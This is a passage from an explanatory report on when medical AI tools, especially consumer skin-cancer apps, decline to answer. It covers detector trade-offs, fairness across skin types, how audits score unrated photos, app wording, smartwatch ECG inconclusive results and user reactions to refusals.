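The results also depend on who uses the app. If only 50 of the 1,000 photos were OOD, the same weaker detector would catch 20 of them and refuse about 48 in-scope photos, so roughly seven in ten abstentions would be mistaken.

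### Putting a price on each mistake

Guha Roy and colleagues assign penalties to these outcomes for their skin model. A wrong diagnosis has a penalty of 1, whether the condition is common or rare. Abstaining on a common condition has a penalty of 0.5, because the user can still seek advice elsewhere. Correct diagnoses and abstentions on rare conditions have no penalty. The researchers describe these numbers as rough approximations, which a dermatologist checked.

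Under these penalties, the model should abstain fairly often. Suppose it assigns a one-third probability to a rare disease and the rest to a single common condition. Answering has an expected penalty of 1/3. Abstaining has a penalty of 0.5 if the condition is the common one, so its expected penalty is also 1/3. The model should therefore abstain whenever the probability of a rare disease is above one-third.

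In the test, the best ensemble had its lowest total cost at a threshold that caught 92% of the rare cases. The ensemble's AUROC was 83%, so a threshold that strict probably also turns away many people with common conditions. But 44% of the test cases were rare, compared with about 20% in the records they came from. Among ordinary patients, each rare case caught would come with more mistaken refusals, so the lowest-cost threshold would be more lenient.

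The researchers also checked whether the detector worked equally well for different diseases and skin types. Their baseline was a simpler ensemble with a single "reject" class.

| Subgroup | Rare cases | Baseline AUROC | Best ensemble AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk conditions | 64 | 81.6% | 89.2% |
| Medium-risk conditions | 296 | 77.9% | 81.4% |
| Low-risk conditions | 577 | 75.1% | 83.3% |
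| Skin types 1 and 2 (lightest) | 127 | 75.1% | 82.9% |
| Skin type 3 | 249 | 78.2% | 84.3% |
| Skin type 4 | 215 | 77.1% | 84.8% |
| Skin types 5 and 6 (darkest) | 18 | 77.3% | 94.3% |

The ensemble did best on high-risk conditions, which is encouraging, but dermatologists assigned the risk levels according to the worst that could happen without treatment. Urticaria (hives) counts as high risk because it is occasionally fatal, so the 89.2% is not a detection rate for rare cancers.

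The 94.3% AUROC for the darkest skin is much less certain than it looks, because it comes from only 18 rare cases and 28 common ones, so each rare case accounts for more than 5 percentage points of the result. It also doesn't show whether the app would refuse people with dark skin more often, because it measures only whether rare cases score as less familiar than common cases on the same type of skin. If the familiarity score of every photo of dark skin dropped by the same small amount, the AUROC would stay the same, but an app that used one threshold for all users would refuse more of those photos.

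### When nobody takes over the case

This scoring gives no penalty for abstaining on a rare disease. That is reasonable if a clinician then looks at the case, but a lay user at home may never seek care.

The benefit of abstaining depends on whether the people the app refuses then seek care. Under Guha Roy and colleagues' penalties, answering all 1,000 photos in the example would give a total penalty of 264, with 200 for the unlisted conditions and 64 for the in-scope mistakes. The weaker detector reduces the total to about 201. But if only half of the 80 people it correctly refuses seek care, and going without care is as bad as a wrong diagnosis, the 40 who go without raise the total to 241, which removes most of the benefit. If fewer than about one in five sought care, the app would do no better by abstaining than by answering everybody. This assumes that nobody with a wrong diagnosis seeks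 care, which is too pessimistic in some cases. Someone wrongly told they have melanoma, for example, will probably see a doctor.

The 0.5 can also understate the burden of a mistaken refusal. According to *CAMEO* (2026), the median wait in Canada from a general practitioner's referral to treatment was 28.6 weeks in 2025. This figure is for the health system in general, but it gives an idea of what "see a doctor" can involve. If a million people used the example app and everyone it refused went to a doctor, 40,000 people would go because of a mistaken refusal.

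The harm from abstaining therefore differs from one user to the next. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) writes Chow's rule with an abstention cost $c(x)$ that can vary by case, so the rule can account for this difference. But an app rarely knows whether a user can see a dermatologist this week or can't afford to see one at all.

A dermatologist's help may matter most for home photos. *Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* (Rikhye, Loh and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the Stanford study, compared the model with Stanford's dermatologists. On photos taken in clinics, the dermatologists included the reference diagnosis in their top three 79% of the time, and the model 74%. On photos that patients took themselves, the figures were 87% and 71%. Passing a patient's photo to a dermatologist would therefore have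 helped much more often than passing on a clinic photo, but home apps rarely have that option.

### Whose photos get refused?

An app can accept 95% of in-scope photos overall and still refuse some groups far more often than others. Suppose 40 of the 800 in-scope photos in the example show dark skin. If the app refuses 8 of those and 32 of the other 760, it has still refused 40 photos in total, or 5%. That is 20% of the photos showing dark skin and about 4% of the rest.

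Detectors tend to make this kind of error because they look for what is rare. *FairOD* (2020) warns that they can flag members of minorities just because those groups make up a small part of the data. *Foundations for Unfairness in Anomaly Detection* (2024) examined detectors that learn to compress photos of faces and flag any that compress badly. These detectors use their limited capacity on the most common features, and many of the faces they flagged belonged to African Americans, who made up less than 15% of the dataset. Confidence thresholds can have a similar effect because models tend to be less confident about groups with few training examples (*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning*, 2026).

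Kim and colleagues' finding that detectors flag darker skin more readily applies only to out-of-distribution photos, and the evidence for it is thin. It held in 13 of 18 comparisons across six detection methods and three sets of images. The largest gaps came from two unknown diseases that together had only 19 images of dark skin. On the third set, which had 326 such images, their best method had an AUROC of 92.3% for dark skin and 89.3% for light.

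Koole and colleagues found the opposite pattern with uncertainty, which was lower for darker skin. They warn against reading this as equal performance across skin types. Their test set had almost no malignant lesions on the darkest skin type and only a handful on the next two, so most of the images were easy. An app that used this uncertainty score to decide when to abstain might rarely refuse people with dark skin, and the data can't show whether its answers to them would be safe.

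### Why abstaining can widen gaps in accuracy

Abstaining can also widen the accuracy gap between groups among the people who do get an answer. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested confidence thresholds on five datasets of photos, text and chest X-rays. As the models abstained more, average accuracy rose on all five datasets, but accuracy for the worst-off group often rose more slowly and sometimes fell.

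When the models went from answering every item to answering half on a set of sentence pairs, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% for the worst-off group and from 77% to 95% for the next group. On celebrity photos, where the task was to identify hair colour, the worst-off group's accuracy fell as the models abstained more.

Abstaining when unsure can lower a model's accuracy for a group if the model is often confident in its wrong answers about that group. Suppose it diagnoses 60 of 100 people correctly, and is confident about 30 of those diagnoses and 30 of the 40 incorrect ones. If it answers only when confident, its accuracy for this group falls from 60% to 50%.

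The task of detecting fluid around the lung in chest X-rays shows how such confidence can arise. Doctors often treat this fluid with a chest tube, so models can learn to look for tubes and other devices instead of fluid, and then miss patients who have fluid but no tube. These patients most need the diagnosis because they may still be untreated. As the models abstained more, accuracy for the worst-off group sometimes rose a little and sometimes fell.

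Skin models may take similar shortcuts. Koole and colleagues noticed that nearly all the non-malignant images their models were most certain about contained a measurement marker. Clinicians place these markers beside lesions they want to measure, so a model could confidently label a marked melanoma "non-malignant". The researchers didn't measure how often this happened.

Jones and colleagues also tried training models to be about equally accurate for every group before any abstention. Abstaining then improved accuracy for all groups. This training requires knowing which group each example belongs to, but only about 15% of the images in Koole and colleagues' collection have a recorded skin type.

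Developers could instead set a separate threshold for each group, an option that *Outlier Detection Bias Busted* (2024) discusses. An app would have to ask for the user's skin tone or estimate it. Separate thresholds could equalise refusal rates, but they would not make the diagnoses more accurate. If a model is less accurate on dark skin, accepting more of those photos replaces refusals with wrong answers.

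The Stanford study found no link between skin type and accuracy, but only 63 of the 1,480 patients with a known skin type had one of the two darkest types. The margin of error on the model's accuracy for those 63 is about 11 percentage points either way, so the study could have missed a sizeable gap.

### Is refusing safer than misdiagnosing?

Developers might reply that these drawbacks are acceptable because someone whose app reports "ordinary mole" may ignore a cancer, while someone who gets no answer loses only a little time. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, a review of skin imaging, similarly warns that a system that can't recognize unfamiliar inputs may answer confidently when deferring would be safer.

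When a photo shows a disease that isn't on the app's list, abstaining is right as long as the user then seeks care, because any diagnosis the app could give would be wrong. But the app can't identify those photos, so its threshold for abstaining also affects all other users. Refusing every photo would prevent all misdiagnoses but make the app useless.

In the worked example, the best policy depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than a needless refusal. Guha Roy and colleagues assume it is twice as bad, which gives a total penalty of 400 for refusing everyone and 264 for answering everyone. Refusing everyone becomes better than answering everyone when a wrong answer is more than about three times as bad, and better than using the detector that catches 40% when it is more than about four times as bad. With the detector that catches 99%, the app remains worth using until a wrong answer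 is about twelve times as bad. Someone who thinks misdiagnosis is far worse than refusal therefore has a case for a much stricter threshold, or for not offering an app with a weak detector.

Some designs list several possible conditions instead of giving a single answer or refusing. The Stanford model could lengthen its list from three conditions to as many as seven when it was less certain. The reference diagnosis was then on the list for 85% of clinic cases and 83% of patients' own photos, up from 74% and 71%. A longer list helps when several conditions the model can recognize look alike, but it can't include a disease the model wasn't trained to recognize.

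A tool can also show its prediction with a warning, which Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) call selective friction in *Unequal Uncertainty*. They studied UK law on lending and on predicting reoffending, where a trained official makes the final decision. They argue that abstention creates two tracks, and that people from under-represented groups more often end up in the one without the model's help. They consider a warning easier to defend under the Equality Act 2010 because everyone still gets the prediction, but they aren't sure that it improves decisions. Their argument applies best to in-scope photos that are hard to classify. If the disease isn't one the tool can name, the prediction is wrong, and a lay user lacks the training to overrule it.

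Developers can also reduce the number of people they have to refuse. Rikhye and colleagues adjusted their model's probabilities to match the mix of diseases at Stanford, without training it on any new photos. This raised its top-three accuracy by about 4 percentage points on clinic photos and 8 on patients' own. They then retrained the original model with Stanford cases, chosen to favour conditions that were less common in its training data. Accuracy rose from 73% to 84% on clinic photos and from 70% to 80% on patients' own.

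## What do consumer apps do today with inputs they cannot judge?

Most skin apps on sale seem to give an answer for almost any photo. How often they give no answer is harder to establish, because researchers who audit them usually report how many answers were right and seldom count the photos that got none.

A team led by Northwestern Medicine published the most recent audit of skin cancer apps on 1 December 2026, in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*. According to International Business Times' *AI Skin Cancer Apps Fail Accuracy Test* (2026), the researchers chose ten apps from Apple's and Google's app stores and uploaded photos of 193 lesions. Biopsies had shown that 110 were benign and 83 were cancerous or precancerous, including 20 melanomas. To pass, an app had to flag at least 90% of the cancerous or precancerous lesions (sensitivity) and clear at least 80% of the benign ones (specificity).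 None of the ten apps met both thresholds.

Гоменюк (2026) reports in *Приложения с искусственным интеллектом плохо распознали рак кожи*, an article for a Russian science magazine, that AI apps for detecting skin cancer ranged from 42.2% to 96.4% in sensitivity and from 0% to 80% in specificity. One app missed all 20 melanomas. Two others caught every melanoma, but neither had a specificity above 15%.

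A specificity of 0% means that an app flagged every benign lesion. For the user, this amounts to refusing everyone, since every photo leads to the same advice to see a doctor. But the app presents that advice as a finding about this particular mole, so the user cannot tell that it contains no information. The app that missed all 20 melanomas is more dangerous, because its users would have had no warning of their cancer. Angela Lamb, a dermatologist who did not take part in the study, said in ABC News' *Doctors warn about skin cancer detection app use* (2026) that the apps can give "false reassurance" or make people "overly anxious".

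News coverage of the study doesn't mention how the researchers scored photos that an app failed to assess. However, the lowest and highest sensitivities, 42.2% and 96.4%, match 35 and 80 of the 83 lesions, and neither matches a whole number of lesions if a handful are left out of the total. The researchers therefore probably counted every lesion for the apps with those scores. Either those apps answered each time, or the researchers treated a refusal as one of the two answers.

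Trained clinic staff took the photos, so the apps might do worse on pictures taken at home. But every benign lesion in the study had worried a clinician enough to biopsy it, and ordinary moles may be easier to identify as benign. The sample also included too few patients with darker skin. The researchers didn't name the apps, so users can't find out whether theirs is the one that missed all the melanomas. Six of the 16 apps that originally qualified for the study had disappeared by April 2026.

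### Four apps and some unusual diagnoses

Shah and Agarwal (2026), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Applications on a Diverse Skin Image Set*, did name the apps they tested. They drew 102 images from Stanford's Diverse Dermatology Images, the small collection on which Bezerra and colleagues' models were only 17% accurate. Half of the images showed cancers, and the set was evenly divided among light, medium and dark skin. One of the researchers, who did not know the diagnoses, uploaded each image to every app three times.

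| App | Cancers flagged (of 51) | Benign lesions cleared (of 51) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | 30 | 41 |
| Rash Detector | 17 | 42 |
| Rash ID | 22 | 33 |
| Skin Scanner Dermatology & Acne | 26 | 31 |

Together the apps flagged fewer than half of the cancers and missed 62.5% of the melanomas. They named the correct diagnosis 22% of the time overall, 25% for the lightest skin and 18% for the darkest, but that gap is only nine correct answers out of 136.

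The images included several cancers that a consumer app may not have been trained to recognize, such as Kaposi sarcoma, which grows from the cells lining blood and lymph vessels. Shah and Agarwal report that, for one example on dark skin, three apps diagnosed a harmless dark mark left by inflammation and the fourth diagnosed a bruise. It isn't clear whether any of the four had Kaposi sarcoma on its list of possible diagnoses. Either way, a user with this cancer would have received a diagnosis of something harmless, and none of the reported answers hinted at an unfamiliar disease.

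The results include a score from each of the four apps for all 102 images. The researchers excluded a fifth app, AI Dermatologist, because it returned error messages for most of the images. It was the only app known to have left so many images unscored. The errors could have come from a sensible quality check, since the image files were fairly small, or from a malfunction. These explanations have very different implications for user safety, but the audit's results can't be used to distinguish them because the app was excluded.

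The study also left out apps that offer a remote consultation with a dermatologist, and it could not test Aysa, an app that asks for the user's age and symptoms as well as a photo. Both designs give an app another way to assess a case when a photo is not enough. *Imaging in Cutaneous Melanoma* notes that some apps send photos to a dermatologist instead of rating them with an algorithm. A dermatologist may recognise a disease that an algorithm never learned, so these audits may exclude the apps that are best at handling unfamiliar cases.

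Models newer than GPT-4o still make similar mistakes. Lynch (2026), in *A 10-year-old CNN outperforms frontier LLMs for skin cancer diagnosis*, gave GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 an ordinary photo and a dermatoscope image of each of 200 biopsied lesions, and asked them to choose from six diagnoses. They got 84 and 85 right, or about 42%. A small image network from 2015, which Lynch had fine-tuned on public skin images, got 125 right. Both LLMs mistook an early melanoma on an ear for a seborrhoeic keratosis and advised that the patient could be discharged. These scores can't be compared directly with GPT-4o's, because Lynch supplied an extra image of each lesion and a short list of possible answers.

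Practical Dermatology's *Apps To Detect Skin Cancer* reports that apps were 59% accurate on average, and that algorithms were only 6% accurate for a diagnosis they had not been trained on. The 6% figure is older and seems to be Combalia and colleagues' result for research algorithms, not apps, because Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center's *A Warning Against Using Phone Apps To Detect Skin Cancer* attributes the tests on unfamiliar conditions to a separate paper. Nobody seems to have measured accuracy on such conditions for apps that consumers can download.

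### Rating lesions the app was not built for

SkinVision's history shows what can happen when users photograph something outside an app's scope. *Algorithm based smartphone apps to assess risk of skin cancer in adults* (Freeman, Dinnes and colleagues, 2020) reviewed nine studies of skin-cancer apps, several of which tested SkinVision. In a German study of pigmented lesions, such as moles, the original version rated 73% of melanomas as high risk. But many skin cancers have little or no pigment. When a Dutch team then tested the app on a mixture of pigmented and non-pigmented lesions, it rated only 26% of the cancers and precancers (about 9 of 35) as high risk.

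The Dutch researchers kept every image to imitate real use, so the app also rated the other 26 lesions as low or moderate. Part of the drop may be because the German study counted only melanomas as cancers, while the Dutch one included other types. Scope still seems to have been a large part of the problem, because when the company recalibrated the app for non-pigmented lesions, sensitivity on the same 108 test lesions rose to 71%, although specificity fell from 75% to 56%.

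When the app also used people's answers to questions about the lesion's texture, shape and symptoms, sensitivity reached 80% and specificity 78%. The answers gave the app information that was missing from the photo, so both figures improved at once, which changing the threshold can't achieve.

A later test kept most unsuitable inputs away from the app. In *Over-Detection of Melanoma-Suspect Lesions by a CE-Certified Smartphone App*, Jahn, Navarini and colleagues (2022) used SkinVision on 1,204 pigmented lesions at a hospital in Basel. The study excluded patients with the two darkest skin types and used one model of phone. The app rated 224 lesions as high risk, while dermatologists considered nine suspicious. Biopsies of 61 lesions found six melanomas, of which the app and the dermatologists had each flagged five. But the app also flagged 40% of the biopsied lesions that were not melanomas,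 while the dermatologists flagged about 7%.

Researchers had already screened the inputs behind these results. At home, the app has to screen inputs itself or persuade the user to do it. The Basel study does not show whether the app would give a rating, refuse to give one or warn that its result is unreliable if someone with very dark skin photographed a pink, scaly patch.

None of these audits tested an app with a photo of a face or a pet, or with a deliberately blurred photo, and no other published audit of consumer skin apps seems to have either. Park and colleagues tested their portraits on a research classifier that consumers can't download. This test would be cheap to run on consumer apps and easy to score. An app that failed would probably also fail to recognise when a skin disease isn't on its list, although an app that passed might still miss such diseases.

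### The photos that disappear from the results

Older studies contain evidence, usually in their lists of exclusions, that apps sometimes fail to produce a rating. Freeman and colleagues found that the share of lesions left unrated ranged from 1.6% to 45.2%. Six of the nine studies in their review excluded these lesions from their accuracy figures, which they warn may have made the apps look more accurate than they were.

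The 45.2% comes from a study of SkinVision at a Dutch skin cancer awareness day. In most of the other studies, clinicians selected the lesions, often because they planned to remove them. In this one, members of the public chose which of their own lesions to have checked, which is closer to how people use an app at home. Clinicians took the photos and tried up to five times per lesion, but the app still gave no rating for 90 of the 199 lesions.

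Of the 109 lesions the app rated, dermatologists judged nine to be cancerous or precancerous. The app rated six of those nine as high risk, a sensitivity of 67%. If the 90 unrated lesions contained the same proportion of cancers and precancers, there would be about seven more. Counting those as missed would reduce the sensitivity to 6 of 16, or about 38%.

The proportion among the unrated lesions could also be higher. In the studies, it was difficult to get clear images of large lesions, ulcerated tumours, tanned skin and skin folds. An ulcerated tumour needs a doctor's attention whether or not an app can analyse it. If an app fails most often on such lesions, leaving them out excludes some of the people who most need care.

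Repeated attempts can also hide the problem. Two studies allowed up to ten tries per lesion, and one excluded any lesion that an app was still "unable to analyse" after the tenth. A user at home might give up sooner, or keep trying until the app happened to produce a rating.

The German study of SkinVision took at least three photos of each lesion. It excluded 13 lesions that received both high-risk and low-risk ratings, 18 more whose three photos produced three different ratings, and 20 with unusable images, leaving 51 of 195 lesions out of the results. Someone who took a single photo of one of the 31 inconsistently rated lesions would have seen only one rating and had no reason to suspect that another photo would change it.

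### One app, three accuracy figures

Suppose an app analyses photos of 100 melanomas and 100 benign moles. It flags 72 of the melanomas, clears 8 and cannot assess 20. It flags 16 of the moles, clears 64 and cannot assess 20. Researchers can score the unassessed photos in three ways.

| Treatment of unassessed photos | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 72 of 80 (90%) | 64 of 80 (80%) |
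| Counted as benign results | 72 of 100 (72%) | 84 of 100 (84%) |
| Counted as referrals to a doctor | 92 of 100 (92%) | 64 of 100 (64%) |

The app behaves the same way in all three rows. If the researchers leave out the unassessed photos, it exactly meets both targets in the *Annals* study. Under either of the other rules, it fails one of them.

A 2022 audit of melanoma apps counted indeterminate outputs as benign. This treats an unassessed melanoma as a missed one, which is cautious. But it also counts every benign mole that the app failed to assess as correctly classified, so an app that never produced a clear result would have a specificity of 100%.

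Intermediate ratings raise a similar difficulty. SkinVision rates lesions as low, medium or high risk, but Jahn and colleagues recorded only the high-risk ratings and grouped the rest as benign. Freeman and colleagues describe an earlier version in which a moderate-risk result came with advice to consult a doctor. If the version tested in Basel gave the same advice, some of the 980 lesions in the benign group would have led to an appointment. Freeman and colleagues report some results twice, once with moderate ratings counted as alarms and once without. In the Dutch study, counting them as alarms raised SkinVision's sensitivity by 17 to 57 percentage points and lowered its specificity by 11 to 45.

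The best rule for counting photos that an app fails to assess depends on what users do next. Counting a failure as a referral is fair if they all see a doctor, but a failure on a cancerous lesion should count as a missed cancer if they all take it as good news. Until researchers know which response is more common, they can report how many cancers and how many benign lesions an app flagged, cleared and failed to assess, so that readers can apply any of the three rules. Freeman and colleagues similarly ask future studies to report complete data, including failures caused by poor images.

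An app can leave more melanomas unrated than it wrongly clears. Freeman and colleagues imagine 1,000 adults, 30 of whom have a melanoma, using an app with a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 79%. It would miss about four melanomas and raise more than 200 false alarms. If the app also failed to assess 45% of lesions, as SkinVision did at the awareness day, and failed equally often on melanomas and benign lesions, about 14 people with melanoma would get no rating and only about two would get a false all-clear. The app's sensitivity, calculated on the lesions it rated, would still be 88%.

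### What the screens say

Freeman and colleagues also collected the wording that apps displayed with their ratings. Their review covers app versions from 2019 and earlier, and several of the apps have since disappeared.

| App | Low risk | Moderate risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkinVision | "Not much to worry about"; monitor for changes | "Some chaotic growth"; consult a doctor | "Abnormal growth"; consult a doctor as soon as possible |
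| TeleSkin skinScan | "Typical" | None | "Atypical" |
| SpotMole | Okay; see a doctor if still concerned | None | "Problematic"; consult a doctor |
| Dr Mole | No specific action | Consult a specialist | Consult a specialist immediately |
| Mole Detective | Monitor; no consultation needed | "Symptoms of melanoma"; monitor and book an annual skin check | "Several symptoms of melanoma"; consult a dermatologist |

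None of these categories is for a lesion that the app can't judge. "Moderate risk" is a rating of the lesion, though it may look like an admission of doubt, and a user could reasonably take it to mean that the app understood the photo and found something mildly suspicious. Mole Detective told users with this rating that they had symptoms of melanoma and suggested an annual appointment, which is a long time to wait with a melanoma. It and another app, MelApp, were later withdrawn after US regulators took action over deceptive claims.

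SpotMole's low-risk message is the only one in the table that tells reassured users to see a doctor if they remain concerned. This simple safety-net advice helps even when the app has misjudged the photo without detecting any problem. It would help more if it listed the changes that should cause concern.

All the apps that Freeman and colleagues reviewed carried a disclaimer that the results were only a guide and could not replace medical advice. The review criticises this as an attempt to avoid responsibility for harm. Disclaimers are also weak warnings about unfamiliar inputs because they are the same for every photo. Someone with an ordinary mole and someone with a rare tumour see the same sentence, so it can't help either decide how much to trust the result.

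A disclaimer could be more useful if it described the app's scope, such as which conditions it covers and which skin types the company tested it on. But companies often publish little of this information. In 2024, Wongvibulsin and colleagues analysed 41 dermatology apps with AI features for *JAMA Dermatology*. ReachMD's *Analysis of Dermatology Mobile Apps with AI Capability Reveals Weaknesses, Transparency Concerns* (2024) reports that they found problems with transparency and validation, and limited evidence that the apps worked. A company that hasn't measured how its app performs on a group of people or diseases can't accurately tell users where the app's competence ends.

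### How the Apple Watch reports an inconclusive recording

The ECG app on the Apple Watch checks for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke. The user makes a recording by resting a finger on the watch's crown for 30 seconds. If the app can't classify the recording as either atrial fibrillation or a normal rhythm, it can give "inconclusive" as the result.

Apple's developer documentation divides inconclusive recordings into four kinds: low heart rate, high heart rate, poor reading and other. The heart-rate limits define the range in which the app checks for atrial fibrillation, which was 50 to 120 beats per minute in the first version and 50 to 150 in the second. The app can enforce these limits just by counting heartbeats. Skin apps have few measurements this simple, but they could ask for the user's age or the part of the body and decline cases outside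 the range the company tested.

Apple tested the first version of its Apple Watch ECG app on about 600 people, and it could not classify 12.2% of the recordings. Among those it did classify, it detected atrial fibrillation with a sensitivity of 98.3% and a specificity of 99.6%. In *Clinical Validation of 5 Direct-to-Consumer Wearable Smart Devices to Detect Atrial Fibrillation* (2023), Mannhart and colleagues tested five devices on 201 hospital patients in Basel. They found that 18% of the Apple Watch's recordings were inconclusive, compared with 17% to 26% for the other four devices. With inconclusive recordings included, the Apple Watch had a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 75%. The two studies had different patients, but much of the gap in accuracy probably comes from how each study counted inconclusive recordings.

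When a recording is inconclusive, Apple advises users to talk to a doctor if they keep getting the same result or feel unwell. Its app also warns that it never checks for signs of a heart attack, so that users with chest pain don't rely on it. This warning is much more specific than a general statement that the app can't replace medical advice.

Even so, the word "inconclusive" can leave the cause unclear. Apple lists possible causes that include a loose strap, an arm that wasn't resting on a table, a pacemaker and a heart rhythm that the app isn't designed to recognise. Trying again would help only with the first two.

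## What do people do when a tool declines to answer?

When an app shows "cannot assess", the user still has to decide what to do about the spot on their skin. They can take another photo, see a clinician, try a different tool, assume the spot is harmless or give up. The best choice depends partly on why the tool declined, which the user often doesn't know.

| Response | When it makes sense | How it can go wrong |
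|---|---|---|
| Take another photo | The first was blurred, dark or badly framed | A later photo of an unfamiliar disease gets past the check |
| Seek care | The tool doesn't know the condition, or the spot might be dangerous | A long wait, or a visit that wasn't needed |
| Ask another tool | The second tool covers more conditions | The second tool answers every photo, including those it can't judge |
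| Assume all is well | Never because of a refusal alone | False reassurance |
| Give up | The spot has already healed | A dangerous condition gets worse in the meantime |

Audits of skin apps can't show how often people choose each response, because researchers or clinic staff usually handled the photos. Most of the evidence below therefore comes from other fields, including chatbots, financial advice, hospital medicine, genetic testing and heart monitoring.

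### Trying again until a photo gets through

Suppose an app's familiarity check catches 90% of photos of diseases missing from its list, so that each photo has a 10% chance of slipping past. If every new photo is an independent trial, the chance that at least one of $n$ photos gets an answer is

$$1 - (1 - 0.1)^n$$

This comes to 27% for three photos, 41% for five and 65% for ten. Any answer the tool gives is wrong, and the user sees it displayed with the same confidence on the fifth try as on the first.

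A 90% catch rate is also optimistic, since Guha Roy and colleagues' best detector caught about 40% of rare diseases on the more favourable reading of their results. At that rate, the same formula gives a user an 84% chance of getting an answer within two photos and a 99% chance within five.

Real retakes are not independent, though. The second photo shows the same disease on the same skin, usually through the same phone, so much of what made the first one unfamiliar remains. Suppose the check always rejects photos from three-quarters of the users with unlisted diseases. The other quarter have lesions that look more like an ordinary mole, and each of their photos has a 40% chance of passing. Averaged across both groups, a photo still has a 10% chance of passing, but after five tries only 23% of all users with unlisted diseases have an answer, compared with 41% if the tries were independent.

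Users who want an answer can change the light, angle or framing until the app accepts the photo, and one of those changes may hide the feature that made the lesion look unfamiliar. The chance of acceptance could therefore rise with each try. To find out whether it does, developers could test several photos of each lesion, ideally taken by users who are trying to get an answer, and report the share of users who ever get one.

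Some people can be more likely than others to get inconclusive results from a smartwatch ECG. In *Continuous smartwatch monitoring after atrial fibrillation ablation*, 20 patients made 3,604 watch ECGs over a year, and 185 (5%) were inconclusive. If every recording had the same independent chance of being inconclusive, and each patient had made the average of 180 recordings, the middle half of patients would have had rates between about 4% and 6%. The actual middle half ranged from 1.4% to 10.8%. Some patients made only a few recordings, which widens the range, but lasting differences between people probably explain part of it. If a watch can't classify someone's usual heart rhythm, another recording will probably be inconclusive too.

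### Why a wrong answer can please more than a refusal

People may keep trying or turn to another tool because they dislike getting no answer. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 599 US adults to rate a chatbot's responses to 18 general questions, some of them about health. Every participant saw a mix of true and false answers. One group saw no refusals, two groups saw 2 refusals and two saw 4. In each pair of groups, one was told only that the chatbot was unable to answer, while the other was also given a reason, either that it had found too little information or that the information conflicted.

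Participants rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. The average scores for refusals were low in all four groups.

| Refusals among 18 responses | Without a reason | With a reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.23 | 1.91 |
| 4 | 1.24 | 1.41 |

Giving a reason clearly helped when refusals were rare. When they were frequent, the improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

In all four groups, participants liked true answers best, then false answers, then refusals. They preferred false answers to refusals even though they rated the false answers about 0.8 points less accurate than the true ones on a five-point scale. But nobody had told them which answers were false, so the experiment doesn't show that people prefer an answer they know is wrong to a refusal.

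A chatbot's occasional refusals didn't make participants think its other answers were more accurate. In a well-designed app, those answers should be more accurate, because the app withholds the ones most likely to be wrong. Users who don't realize this may trust a careful app too little, but they are also less likely to assume that an app can recognize their disease just because it accepted their photo.

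All five groups had about the same overall opinion of the chatbot. But people with a strong need for definite answers rated the chatbot that never refused 0.41 points higher than the ones that did. These people were also somewhat worse at telling true answers from false ones, so the users who most dislike refusals may also be the most easily misled by wrong answers.

Nahar and colleagues measured satisfaction, not what people did next. The participants hadn't chosen the questions and had nothing at stake. A person with a worrying mole might find a refusal more upsetting, or might be glad the app didn't guess. Still, a company that tunes its app to please users could end up rewarding it for guessing.

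The experiment's refusal rates, 11% and 22%, are realistic for some health tools. *Accuracy and interpretability of smartwatch electrocardiogram for early detection of atrial fibrillation* pools earlier studies and finds that about 15% of watch ECGs are inconclusive. SkinVision did not rate 45% of lesions at the Dutch awareness day. However, someone who photographs one mole may get only one refusal, so the finding about frequent refusals applies better to regular users.

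A dissatisfied user can easily install a second app, and most skin apps seem to answer almost any photo, so a refusal can lead to a diagnosis from a less careful app.

Professionals have reacted better to refusals that come with a reason. *Learning from AVA* (Karnatak, Chatila and colleagues, 2026) studied an assistant that answers questions from more than 4,000 World Bank reports. When the reports don't support an answer, it briefly explains why and suggests other ways to ask. More than 2,200 policy and development professionals took part over five months. The researchers interviewed 20 of them and found that users took these refusals as a sign of what the system covered and a reason to trust it. But these users check sources for a living, and they could respond to a refusal by rewording the question, which wouldn't solve the problem for a patient with an unfamiliar rash.

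### Do people still follow the tool's next piece of advice?

An app may decline to rate one mole and then urge the user to have another one checked. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI's abstention changes how people treat later advice. They published their analysis plan in advance and analysed data from 455 people, who each made eight personal finance decisions. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's response and could then change their choice.

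One group received the AI's advice on every decision, while the other saw "No advice available" on two of the middle four. The researchers told the second group that the AI would give advice when its input was likely to help, but they picked the two decisions at random. They then compared how often each group switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two decisions.

Among the 115 people who rated their own financial skills highest, acceptance was higher with the AI that sometimes abstained (53.3%) than with the one that always gave advice (38.2%). Among the other 340, acceptance was lower with the abstaining AI (68.1% versus 73.4%). This drop could be due to chance, but the difference between the two groups' reactions was statistically significant.

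Abstaining seems to have kept self-rated experts from becoming less willing to accept advice. When their first choice was wrong, experts who received constant advice accepted it 57% of the time early on and 41% later, while those with the abstaining AI accepted it 61% and then 67% of the time. Wolczynski and colleagues suggest that constant advice tires experts because they have to weigh each recommendation against their own opinion. Experts reported less mental effort with the abstaining AI, but the estimated effect of this on acceptance was only about 2 percentage points, compared with an overall gap of 15 points between the two AIs.

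Most skin app users presumably don't consider themselves experts on skin disease, so they would probably react more like the second group. If that group's small drop is real, a refusal could make patients slightly less likely to follow a later recommendation to see a doctor. Some lay users may still react like the experts, since reactions in this experiment depended on confidence rather than accuracy on the tasks.

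The experiment differs from a health app in other ways. The AI's advice was always sound, and its abstentions were unrelated to how hard a decision was, whereas an app should decline the cases it can't judge. The experiment also measured how people used later advice, but it matters more for patients what they do about the mole the app declined to rate.

### Taking no answer as good news

The closest medical evidence on that point comes from clinicians. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues gave 259 hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, a severe breathing problem. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, any combination of these, or none. The clinicians decided whether to treat each condition.

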